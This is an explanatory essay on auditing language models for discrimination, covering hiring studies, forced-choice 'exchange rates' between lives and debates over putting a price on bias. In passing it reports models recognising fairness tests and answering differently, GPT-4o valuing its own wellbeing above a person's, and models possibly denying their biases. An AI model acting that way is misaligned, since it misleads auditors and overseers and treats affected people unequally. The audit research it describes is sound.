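The two columns measure slightly different things, because employers judge each application on its own and can reject everybody, whereas each model had to pick one of two candidates. When a model chooses between a man and a woman with the same qualifications, a ratio of 1.13 means it picks the woman 53% of the time. The size of the contrast also depends on which human study you use. In a large experiment with Fortune 500 companies, which Wang and colleagues also cite, the ratio for Black applicants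 was about 0.91, much closer to 1 than the 0.68 in the table.

Ratios also depend on how selective an employer is. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, the callback rates were about one in 10 for White-sounding names and one in 15 for African American-sounding names, a ratio of 0.67 and a gap of about 3 percentage points. An employer who called back half of all White applicants and applied the same logit penalty to Black applicants would call back 39% of them. The ratio would be 0.78, which looks milder, but the gap would be 11 points, so more than three times as many applicants would lose a callback.

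Wang and colleagues compare the female advantage to about one year of education, the Black advantage to eight months and the disability penalty to roughly six months. These compensating differences are smaller when their coefficients are converted into work experience, because the models gave it much more weight than education. Being female is then worth less than three months of experience, and being Black less than two.

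The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study treated a White-sounding name as equivalent to eight years of experience. The models' bias was in the opposite direction and equivalent to two months of experience, which makes the employers' bias more than 50 times as large. Measured by the logarithm of the selection ratio, the employers' bias is only about five times as large. The two comparisons differ mostly because the models reward experience far more strongly than those employers did.

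### Older and newer models

Many of the audits that found models favouring White men tested models that developers have since replaced. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models the same test, based on 6,006 real job advertisements. For each advertisement, they created four pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The models answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each candidate separately.

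GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones. None of the 13 models released since significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine significantly favoured Black-sounding ones. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or sex.

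Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the initial stage. The study includes only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation as a whole, but it is good evidence that GPT-3.5's results are a poor guide to current models. The study also shows why an audit must report the direction of a bias. A model that favours Black applicants by 3 points and one that favours White applicants by 3 points have the same average error but exclude different people.

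### A penalty that grows and shrinks

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of that later training directly by comparing ten aligned models with their pre-trained versions. A pre-trained model has only learned to predict text. Alignment, in their usage, is the further training that makes it follow instructions and human norms. They found that alignment worsened the disability penalty by 152% and increased the female and Black advantages by 396% and 413%, respectively.

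These percentages describe changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of selection. Dividing each effect by the coefficient for a year of education converts it to equivalent years of education, and the results look different.

| Candidate | Log-odds before alignment | Log-odds after | Years of education before | Years of education after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
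| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −1.6 | −0.9 |

Measured in years of education, the disability penalty fell by almost half after alignment, and the other two effects barely changed. The disability penalty also fell when measured in work experience, grades, technology skills or general skills.

Before alignment, the models chose almost at random and hardly responded to qualifications. Alignment made them respond more strongly to nearly every attribute. It multiplied the weights on the five qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5, the weights on being female and being Black by about 5, and the weight on disability by 2.5. The disability penalty therefore grew in absolute terms but shrank relative to the weights on qualifications.

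For a disabled candidate, the log-odds matter more because they determine her chance of winning against an equally qualified rival, which fell from 49.1% before alignment to 47.8% after. The model now also gives more weight to everyone's education, but that doesn't help her against such a rival. The education figure shows how much better qualified she would have to be to have an even chance. Neither figure alone can establish whether alignment made the models fairer, and the paper's title reflects only one of them.

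Wang and colleagues suggest that disability fares worse because developers' training data cover it less. In the safety-related part of the data used to align the Olmo 3 models, conversations advocating equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than those advocating equality between the sexes and 40% rarer than those about race. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by retraining a model on more balanced data.

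### Hired more often, offered less

An audit can also find opposite biases in the same models when it asks for different outputs. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 résumés with male or female names, or with neutral names followed by pronouns. In separate requests, they asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire women and generally rated them better qualified, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered them less money. Across all industries, women were offered just under 3 cents less per dollar than men. The largest gap was for consultants hired by Mistral, where women were offered 89 cents for each dollar offered to men.

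If women are 14.46% more likely to get an offer and the offer is 3% lower, their expected pay per application is about 11% higher than men's. By this combined measure, the models favour women. But a woman who gets the job is paid less than a man with the same résumé, and the additional offers that other women receive do not compensate her. The higher salaries of men who are hired likewise do not help the men who miss out on an offer.

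Gerszberg and colleagues also propose a single score for bias, calculated as one minus the p-value of a statistical test. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups were treated alike. The score therefore reflects the strength of the evidence that a difference exists, not the size of the difference. With about 180,000 requests per model, a gap of a few dollars could score almost as high as a gap of thousands.

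The study grew out of a 2024 thesis and tested models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Comparing the audits by Gao and colleagues and by Born and colleagues suggests that the contradiction persists in newer models. Llama 3.3 70B was more likely to select women for interviews, yet recommended that they ask for lower salaries. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant gender gap in interview selection, but they also recommended lower salaries for women.

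The tasks were different. A model choosing whom to interview acts for an employer, while a model giving salary advice acts for the candidate. The advising model might suggest a lower salary to a woman because it predicts that employers will offer women less. If so, its advice would reflect employers' discrimination, and a woman who followed it would still ask for less than she could have.

### When customers want discrimination

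Models may also accept discrimination when equal treatment costs money. In *The Customer Is Always Right?*, Bunel, Tovar and Lefebvre (2026) presented 18 models with short stories about discriminatory hiring, taken from an earlier survey of people. In some stories the employer discriminated because customers disliked the applicant's group, and in others because the employer used group membership to guess how productive an applicant would be. The stories also varied the cost of not discriminating and whether the text included a moral instruction.

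Models and people generally responded to these changes in the same direction. But the customers' dislike swayed the models towards accepting discrimination much more than it swayed people. Becker thought competition would not eliminate this kind of customer prejudice, because an employer can lose money by resisting it. An assistant that defers to customers in this way would add to the pressure on employers to discriminate.

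An experiment of this kind that tested enough different losses could find the one at which a model starts to accept discrimination. That amount would be close to a discrimination coefficient, but it would measure the model's moral judgement rather than its own hiring choices. It would probably be unstable, because moral instructions polarised the models more than they polarised people, and earlier conversation could make a model more permissive. Giving the model a different persona had little effect. The differences between models depended more on their later training than on their size, so developers could presumably reduce the problem.

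### How much depends on the audit

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the conflicting results of audits reflect the models or the design of the audits. It covered five recent models, two open-weight (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three proprietary (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra). An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage.

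The models received 40,726 requests that used names to signal race and sex. They rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, applicants with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than those with White names, about half the advantage in the charity study. The callback gap was −0.2 percentage points, slightly against Black names, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

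A null result is informative only if the test could have found an effect, so the researchers planted artificial biases in some of the triage rankings. When they planted a bias of 0.50 standard deviations, they measured 0.48, but they could not reliably detect a bias of 0.10 or less. With additional data, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest penalty in the charity study, but only in hiring, not in lending or triage.

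Being listed first had a detectable effect, improving an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant, so we can't be confident that order matters more. In the study by Wang and colleagues, order had almost no average effect. Vohra and Ravikiran's title is therefore stronger than their results. They did not find that changing the format reversed a demographic bias, and changing the wording had no detectable effect.

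Their results do show that a bias test can be useless when its purpose is obvious. The models ranked four applications equal every time when they differed only in hobby, neighbourhood or a name signalling race. When the researchers asked afterwards what the request was for, 89% of the models' answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. When the researchers varied the applicants' qualifications as well, the models no longer gave ties, and only 2% of their answers described the request this way.

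The probe used to measure this recognition was also flawed. The models chose each request's purpose from a list, and they called 70% of the disguised requests fairness tests. The list itself seems to have led them to that answer, because they also chose it for 74% of similar requests with no racial contrast.

Vohra and Ravikiran only hinted at each candidate's race through a name, while Wang and colleagues stated it outright, which may explain why Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect. An advantage for Black candidates as large as theirs would raise the 56% callback rate in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test by about 2 points, far outside the interval of −0.5 to +0.2. The models also differed, and averaging results across several models can hide bias in one of them. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black-sounding names by about 1 point, a gap that would shrink to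 0.2 if averaged with four unbiased models.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false reversal themselves. When they compared reworded instructions on a subset of the hiring data, the wording seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to White ones, almost seven times the advantage they had measured. They then noticed that the Black names in the subset were, by chance, on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

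## Exchange rates between human lives

Choice experiments also work without money. An experimenter can ask a model to choose between saving some number of lives in one group and some number in another, and look for the numbers at which it picks each option half the time. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Utility Engineering* and reported that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

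If nationality should not affect how much a life counts, the right exchange rate is one to one, and ten to one would be among the most severe deviations reported. But the ten-to-one figure is a ratio of fitted coefficients, like a willingness-to-pay estimate, and can be wrong in the same ways.

### From forced choices to a ratio

Each prompt contains two outcomes, such as saving ten Americans from terminal illness and saving one Japanese person from it, and the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model may answer only "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times and showed the outcomes in both orders. Testing every pair would have taken many queries, so a program chose the pairs likely to be most informative.

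The next step is to estimate a utility for each outcome. Ten Americans and a hundred Americans count as separate outcomes, each with an average utility μ and its own amount of noise σ. The probability that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)]

where Φ again converts a score into a probability. The researchers then fit a curve to the utilities of each group:

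utility of saving N people = a × ln N + b

The slope a measures how strongly the model responds to the number of people, and b is the utility of saving one person. Because the curve is logarithmic, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. The researchers leave out groups whose utilities don't fit such a curve.

To get the exchange rate, one sets two curves equal. If the curves for Japan and the United States have the same slope, the number of Americans that balances one Japanese person is

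exchange rate = exp[(b(Japan) − b(US)) / a]

This formula also gave the price ratios in the simulated shop ACES, where it used dollars instead of lives. A weak response to price made those ratios large, and a weak response to the number of lives makes the exchange rates large. The table shows three invented models. In each, the utility gap between one Japanese person and one American is 0.5, and the noise term under the square root is 1.

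| Slope a | Picks one Japanese person over one American | Picks ten people over one from the same country | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 69% | 99% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 68% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 59% | 148 |

The three models favour the Japanese person equally often when each option saves one life. Their exchange rates differ because the second and third models barely respond to how many people they save. Saving ten people instead of one only 59% of the time is a serious fault, but a different one from the fault a rate of 148 suggests. The exponential also magnifies the gap, so doubling the gap to 1.0 would square each rate and turn the 12 into 148.

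If the slopes differ, the rate depends on how many lives are at stake. With slopes of 0.2 for Japan and 0.25 for the United States, one Japanese life equals 7.4 American lives, but 1,000 Japanese lives equal only about 1,900 American lives. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into a single rate, which can't show this variation.

### Nationality, race and immigration status

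In GPT-4o's exchange rates, an American life was worth less than a Chinese life, a Chinese life was worth less than a Pakistani life, and one atheist life was worth about ten Christian lives. In a separate experiment with years of healthy life, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues call these biases "morally concerning" and note that the model may deny them if asked directly.

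In October 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium (2025) reran the experiment on newer models and added race, sex and immigration status. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices, a white life was worth one eighth of a Black life and one eighteenth of a South Asian life. In GPT-5's choices, a white life was worth about one twentieth of a life of any other race, and the other races were valued almost equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave similar results. The models' choices also favoured women. A man's life was worth about two thirds of a woman's in Claude Haiku 4.5's choices, and a woman's life was worth 4.35 men's lives in GPT-5 Mini's. Only Grok 4 Fast came close to treating the races and sexes equally.

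The largest ratio came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which valued an undocumented immigrant about 7,000 times as highly as an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that carries out deportations. A logarithmic curve can produce a ratio this large from ordinary choices. With a slope of 0.2 and the same noise as in the table, a model would have a ratio of 7,000 if it picked the immigrant over the agent 96% of the time.

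These results are similar in direction to those of the hiring audits, in which most newer models favoured women and Black applicants, but they differ in size. In hiring, those preferences changed selection rates by a few percentage points.

### How the numbers spread

Pirate Wires, an American online publication, republished the rerun under the headline "AI: White Lives Don't Matter", with a summary saying that most models "massively prefer white men (and ice agents) to suffer more". But the experiment tested whom models would save, and placing a low value on saving someone is different from wanting that person to suffer. Arctotherium had reported that no model gave positive utility to the ICE agents' deaths.

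Arctotherium continued the series with results on political affiliation in November and on sexual orientation and gender identity in December. Statement's *Are AI models racist?*, in the English edition of a Slovak newspaper, reported that AI models often side with migrants at ratios of up to 7,000 to 1. That figure came from one model and one pair of labels.

Arctotherium argues that the rates matter in practice because politicians, judges and generals use language models in their default state, so military analysts might unknowingly get plans that put Pakistani lives ahead of American ones. This argument assumes that a preference measured with two short sentences also affects the military plans a model writes.

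### The case for coherent values

Mazeika and colleagues argue that the preferences belong to a value system that becomes more coherent as models get larger. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would make a quarter of triples circular.

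A single set of utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The researchers could estimate the utilities from a model's internal activity with a simple linear formula, and more capable models had more similar utilities. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

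So the answers aren't random. But a consistent ranking doesn't require values, because any rule that scores every outcome on a single scale will produce a consistent ranking. If a model always picked the more pleasant-sounding sentence, its choices wouldn't be circular either, and a larger model would probably judge pleasantness more consistently.

In the rerun, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" most of the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second least, although the two terms describe largely the same people. A coherent ranking of people would be unlikely to put one group near both ends, so if the model's ranking is coherent, it may be a ranking of phrases.

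### Neutral answers, order and wording

The standard prompt gives a model no way to answer that two lives are equally valuable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries. GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison when that was the midpoint of a five-point scale, but a hierarchy of countries appeared when a four-point scale left out the midpoint.

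This is good evidence that forcing a choice can create a ranking, but it doesn't explain an exchange rate of ten. Suppose a model regards all lives as equal and breaks ties in favour of Japan. It picks one Japanese person over one American, but two Americans over one Japanese person, so its exchange rate is below two. A rate of ten means that the model would usually pick one Japanese person over five Americans. Such a model's choices must depend heavily on nationality or only weakly on the number of lives. *Randomness, Not Representation* compared only one person with one person. Offering the neutral answer with unequal numbers of people would be a more useful test.

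An answer of "no preference" also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. On the dating site, women who said ethnicity didn't matter still favoured men of their own race.

Models often give neutral answers when they are allowed to. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. But answering "depends" is different from being indifferent. A doctor might refuse to choose between two patients without knowing how ill they were, yet have a firm view once she knew.

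The order of the options can't easily explain the rates, because Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders. They also argue that models use position to express indifference. In a convincing example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They also point out that averaging over the orders makes the utilities fit better, but this would happen even if the position bias were just a habit.

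They also tested the effect of wording and context by using seven languages, typing errors, different option labels and rephrased questions, and by placing the question after long software-engineering logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. However, a correlation across many different outcomes mostly reflects large differences in utility, such as that between receiving a kayak and an asteroid hitting Earth. It can stay high while the much smaller differences between nationalities change, and the exchange rates depend on these smaller differences.

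A more important ambiguity is what happens to the people the model doesn't pick. On a literal reading, the model is choosing the better piece of news, not whom to rescue. In an informal rerun of the published code, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life with the original wording to 1.7 when each option also specified that the people in the other one would die. The rate between Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The groups stayed in the same order, but most of the difference between them disappeared. *Utility Engineering*'s first author has also said that the rates move much closer to one when models reason before they answer.

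### The same question inside a task

People usually ask a model for help with a task rather than for its opinion on whose life is worth more, so *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) put the choices inside tasks. The study used 50 outcomes in six domains: human life, money, animals, AI agency, world events and the model's own preservation. Five models compared every pair of outcomes, either while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no task. Each model made 122,500 choices and could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

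The ranking of the 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts. However, 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The last column of the table shows the ratio of each exchange rate's largest value to its smallest across the five contexts, taking the median over all pairs of outcomes.

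| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Average rank correlation, human-life outcomes | Median change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 0.80 | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 0.85 | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 0.80 | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 0.95 | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 0.98 | 3.68× |

The human-life outcomes were one death averted or one year of life added, in each of seven world regions. If a model always ranked deaths averted above years added but otherwise ranked the regions at random, the correlation between its rankings would average about 0.75. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 scored only slightly higher, at 0.80, which suggests they had almost no stable ranking of regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept nearly the same ranking of lives in every context, even though its exchange rates changed the most. Trhlik and colleagues list human life among the unstable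 domains, which is true on average but not for every model.

Averaged over the models, the median change in exchange rates was 2.47×. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divide one outcome's utility by another's, without fitting a curve to different numbers of lives, so their result doesn't mean that a rate of ten would become 25. The 2.47× figure compares the largest of five estimates with the smallest, which picks up some noise. Between two typical contexts, the change was 1.55×. The change exceeded 22× for a tenth of the pairs, probably because some utilities were close to zero, which made the ratio very large, as a price coefficient close to zero does. The value of a life relative to a large sum of money changed less, by a median of 1.89×.

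Some changes in rank would matter if they carried over to real decisions. In the school essay, for six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

In a companion experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly changed the ranking in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. Earlier checks on wording therefore missed a larger source of variation. In the experiment with 50 outcomes, only the Reddit post produced more unusual rankings than the bare question, so the bare question was not a neutral baseline.

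A model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what suits Reddit, much as the hotel prices shifted when the models booked for a different traveller. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects. Either way, a rate measured with the bare question poorly predicts the rate in another task.

### Do the choices predict what models do?

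A model that values some lives more than others might work harder to save the lives it values more. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the forced choices among religions, nationalities, animal species and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so these models have coherent rankings too.

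The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. Each model was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. This outcome came from either the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

Entries that the models wrote for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models were able to write both better and worse entries. Those written with an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8%, while those written when winning would fund something harmful won only 40.5% against entries with no sponsor. The rankings therefore have at most a small effect on the quality of this kind of writing.

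It doesn't rule out an effect on how a model distributes help. A surgeon may operate equally carefully on every patient and still be unfair in deciding whom to treat first. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence in a multi-step task that led to a donation varied with who would receive it, so effort can also depend on the beneficiary.

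Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Similar training on choices between lives could bring the exchange rates in forced choices close to one. Given the mixed results above, however, the model might still treat people unequally in its work.

### What ten to one means

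GPT-4o's ten-to-one ratio is best described as a reproducible tendency under one prompt. Other people have found the same direction with the same code, and similar patterns appear in newer models from several companies. The size of the ratio is much less certain, because it depends on the logarithmic curve and falls below two to one when the prompt spells out who dies. A stable value would also have to show similar rates across different tasks and have some effect on what the model does for users, but the evidence for similar rates is poor and the evidence for an effect is mixed.

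Even a tendency that appears under one prompt can reveal something about a model's training. A model that treats "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" so differently in forced choices is probably affected by those words in some other settings too. But the exchange rate is a poor way to report this, because it expresses a reaction to wording as a number of lives.

The Center for AI Safety, the original researchers' organisation, has since published rankings without such ratios. Its *AI Values Dashboard* covers newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and ranks people, companies and countries. It gives separate scores for each wording of the question, such as which of two countries the model trusts more and which it would rather see gain influence. The scores work like chess ratings, so a gap of 400 points means that a model picks the higher-rated country ten times as often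 as the lower-rated one. This ratio measures how often the model picks each country, not how many lives it would give up.

An auditor who still wants to use lives can publish how often the model saves one Japanese person over one American, over two Americans and over ten, and how often it saves ten people over one when all are from the same country. These four percentages would show whether the model puts nationality ahead of the number of people saved, or barely considers how many people are saved. Before a hospital or an aid agency uses a model, the auditor should also give it the real task, with patient records or funding requests that differ only in nationality, and count how often each nationality gets help.

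## Whether discrimination should be given a price

A statistically sound price for discrimination can still be a bad way to describe it. Suppose a hiring assistant acts as if a woman's application were worth $2,000 a year less than an identical one from a man. An auditor can estimate that figure in the same way as the price of a badge. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have objected to such figures, mostly in debates about government cost-benefit analysis, and several of their objections also apply to audits.

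### The case for a number

An average in dollars reveals discrimination that is hard to see in any one of a model's answers. In a study by Keita and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini played a recruiter, and its salary estimates averaged $899 more for the male versions of 2,484 résumés. For a single résumé, the difference could go either way. A woman who saw only her own estimate could not have told that anything was wrong.

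A price also helps developers decide which faults to fix. A company that knows of fifty faults in its model and has time to fix five needs some way to rank them. Otherwise, it may just fix whichever ones attract the most complaints. Courts also put a monetary value on the harm from discrimination when they award damages.

In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, DeLong argued that people use the method for a practical reason, because it can help them promote whatever values they hold. DeLong was replying to Steven Kelman, who, like many critics of the method, assumed that anyone who prices a value must think only money or happiness matters. Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*, would count moral concerns directly. They argue that if people are worse off because others suffer a wrong, government agencies should include that loss, and that the best way to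 measure it is by what people would pay to prevent it.

Posner and Sunstein make an exception for moral commitments that the law puts off limits. Without it, an agency that counted everybody's willingness to pay would have to count what prejudiced customers would pay to avoid being served by a Black shop assistant.

### Values that money misdescribes

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some comparisons undermine the thing compared, an idea known as constitutive incommensurability. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) explains that our commitments to other people sometimes require us to refuse a comparison. Someone who works out how much money she would take to give up a friend is a poor friend, whatever the sum. Elizabeth Anderson similarly argued that we value different goods in different ways, for example by respecting or loving them, and that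 a single scale leaves out these differences.

Equal treatment seems to be a good of this kind. An employer who would turn women away for $1 million a year, but not for less, may never discriminate in practice because no one offers him that much. But he still doesn't regard women as having an equal claim to the job.

An auditor can reply that a price-equivalent measures a model's behaviour, not the value of equality. Bertrand and Mullainathan equated the benefit of a White-sounding name with that of eight more years of experience, without implying that those years would be fair compensation for racism.

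This reply works only if the auditor uses the $2,000 figure purely as a description. An auditor who uses it to decide how much the bias matters, or how much a company should spend on removing it, is treating it as the value of equal treatment. That value would then be based on the choices of the model under investigation.

### What people refuse to trade

Most people resist such comparisons. According to Fiske and Tetlock's *Taboo Trade-offs*, they find it offensive as well as confusing to be asked what their children or their loyalty to their country are worth in money. Tetlock and colleagues asked 228 people to judge a hospital director. In one version of the story, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants' outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 5.4 if he let the boy die. If he saved the boy, it averaged 1.5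 when he had decided quickly and 3.4 when he had thought for a long time.

In another version, where the director had one liver and two dying children, long deliberation reduced the outrage from 4.4 to 3.2. Participants seem to have thought that the director should deliberate over a choice between two lives, but should not need to when the choice is between a life and money.

Their outrage doesn't prove the comparison is wrong. A hospital with a limited budget has to choose somehow, and $1 million spent on equipment might save several children. The reaction also depends on politics. In another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, proposals to sell votes, organs or adoption rights outraged conservatives, liberals and socialists, while libertarians hardly minded, although the sample included only 12 libertarians.

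Another experiment is closer to the problem of bias in models, because it involved accurate statistics about groups. Participants acted as insurance agents and set the price of a fire policy for a home in a high-risk area. They knew that to make a fair profit, the company needed to charge $1,000 in that area, or $430 if it charged the same price everywhere. Some then learned that 70% of the area's residents were Black. Of the participants with liberal views on race, 27 out of 52 lowered their price, compared with 2 out of 48 of those with conservative views. The liberals lowered it by $190 on average. The risk of fire had not changed, so they were giving up accuracy to avoid charging Black residents more.

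Auditors should expect readers to react similarly. A headline that a model values being male at $2,000 a year may turn readers against the auditor as well as the model.

### When a fine works like a price

A price can also change how people behave. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides the standard evidence, from an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon, and when they were late, a teacher had to wait. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, selected at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of at least ten minutes, and removed it after twelve weeks.

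| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.25 |

Lateness doubled after the fine was introduced, and it didn't fall when the fine was removed. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and now felt that they were paying for a service. The price was reasonable, since babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely arrived more than half an hour late. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on another explanation, which is that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a charge of 10 shekels.

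The experiment was small, and a 1998 draft by Gneezy and Rustichini includes a seventh centre with a fine, where late arrivals barely changed (6.25 a week before the fine and 6.3 during it). In the published paper, they say they left out two centres with incomplete records, apparently including this one. Adding it back would not change the main result, since average late arrivals would still rise from about 7.8 to 14.9 a week.

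Later studies found the opposite effect. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents in 2013, and late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96, as Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction*. The town first consulted parents and told them about the trouble they caused the staff, not about the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. All of the town's centres fined parents, so there is no comparison group, but a 40% fall is hard to dismiss. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues presented the Haifa situation to people in an online survey. Fines reduced the lateness that respondents expected, and the researchers did not find the change in moral attitudes that the first explanation predicts, though people may not behave as they expect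 to.

Fines only sometimes act as prices, and the details of the penalty probably matter a great deal. Nobody pays a price-equivalent, but a regulator could use it to set fines. If a company had to pay $2,000 for each woman its assistant wrongly rejected, it could keep the bias whenever paying was cheaper than retraining the model. The French scheme suggests keeping a further sanction that companies can't avoid by paying. For a hiring assistant, that could be an order to stop using it.

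### Gains that cancel losses

Putting a price on discrimination also makes it easy to offset losses against gains when the two should be counted separately. Suppose an assistant denies 40 women an interview for engineering jobs and gives those interviews to men, and does the reverse for nursing jobs. If the interviews are worth the same, men and women each gain as much as they lose, so the total bias is zero even though 80 people lost an interview because of their sex.

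The auditor can avoid offsetting one group's losses with another's gains by reporting each group's losses in each job separately. This answers the objection about trade-offs between groups, but anyone who puts a price on the losses can still weigh them against some other benefit, such as the employer's savings from using the assistant.

A bias may also have a low price without being mild. If it lowers women's chance of getting a job by two percentage points, the expected loss is $4,000 for a lawyer's job that pays $200,000 and $400 for a cleaner's job that pays $20,000, although the cleaner may need the money more. The price-equivalent also depends on how strongly the model responds to money. It helps if the auditor values every lost job equally and reports each model's price sensitivity alongside the price-equivalent. But the resulting figure is no longer what anyone would pay, and it depends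 on a decision to count the cleaner's job as much as the lawyer's.

### Cost as a defence in court

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978) that the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had illegally discriminated against women by charging them more for their pensions. The department paid retired men and women the same monthly benefit, but women's pensions cost more because women live longer on average. To cover the difference, it required its 2,000 female employees to make contributions 14.84% higher than those of its 10,000 male employees.

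Nobody disputed the statistics, but the Court reasoned that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects individuals, and many women die earlier than the average man. Such a woman would have taken home less pay throughout her career and received nothing in return. The department argued that women as a class got back what they paid in, which is the same kind of cancelling as in the nurses and engineers example. The Court replied that this argument might succeed if the act allowed a cost defence, as the law on price discrimination between customers does, but it found no such defence for sex discrimination in employment.

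Chief Justice Warren Burger of the U.S. Supreme Court dissented. He accepted that an employer can't refuse a woman heavy work because most women are weaker, since she can show that she is strong enough. But nobody can show in advance how long they will live, so he thought the employer should be able to rely on the averages. He also pointed out that the majority would have let the department give every employee the same sum to buy a pension from an insurance company, even though insurers could still offer women less per month. The ruling therefore stopped the employer from charging women more without ensuring equal pensions.

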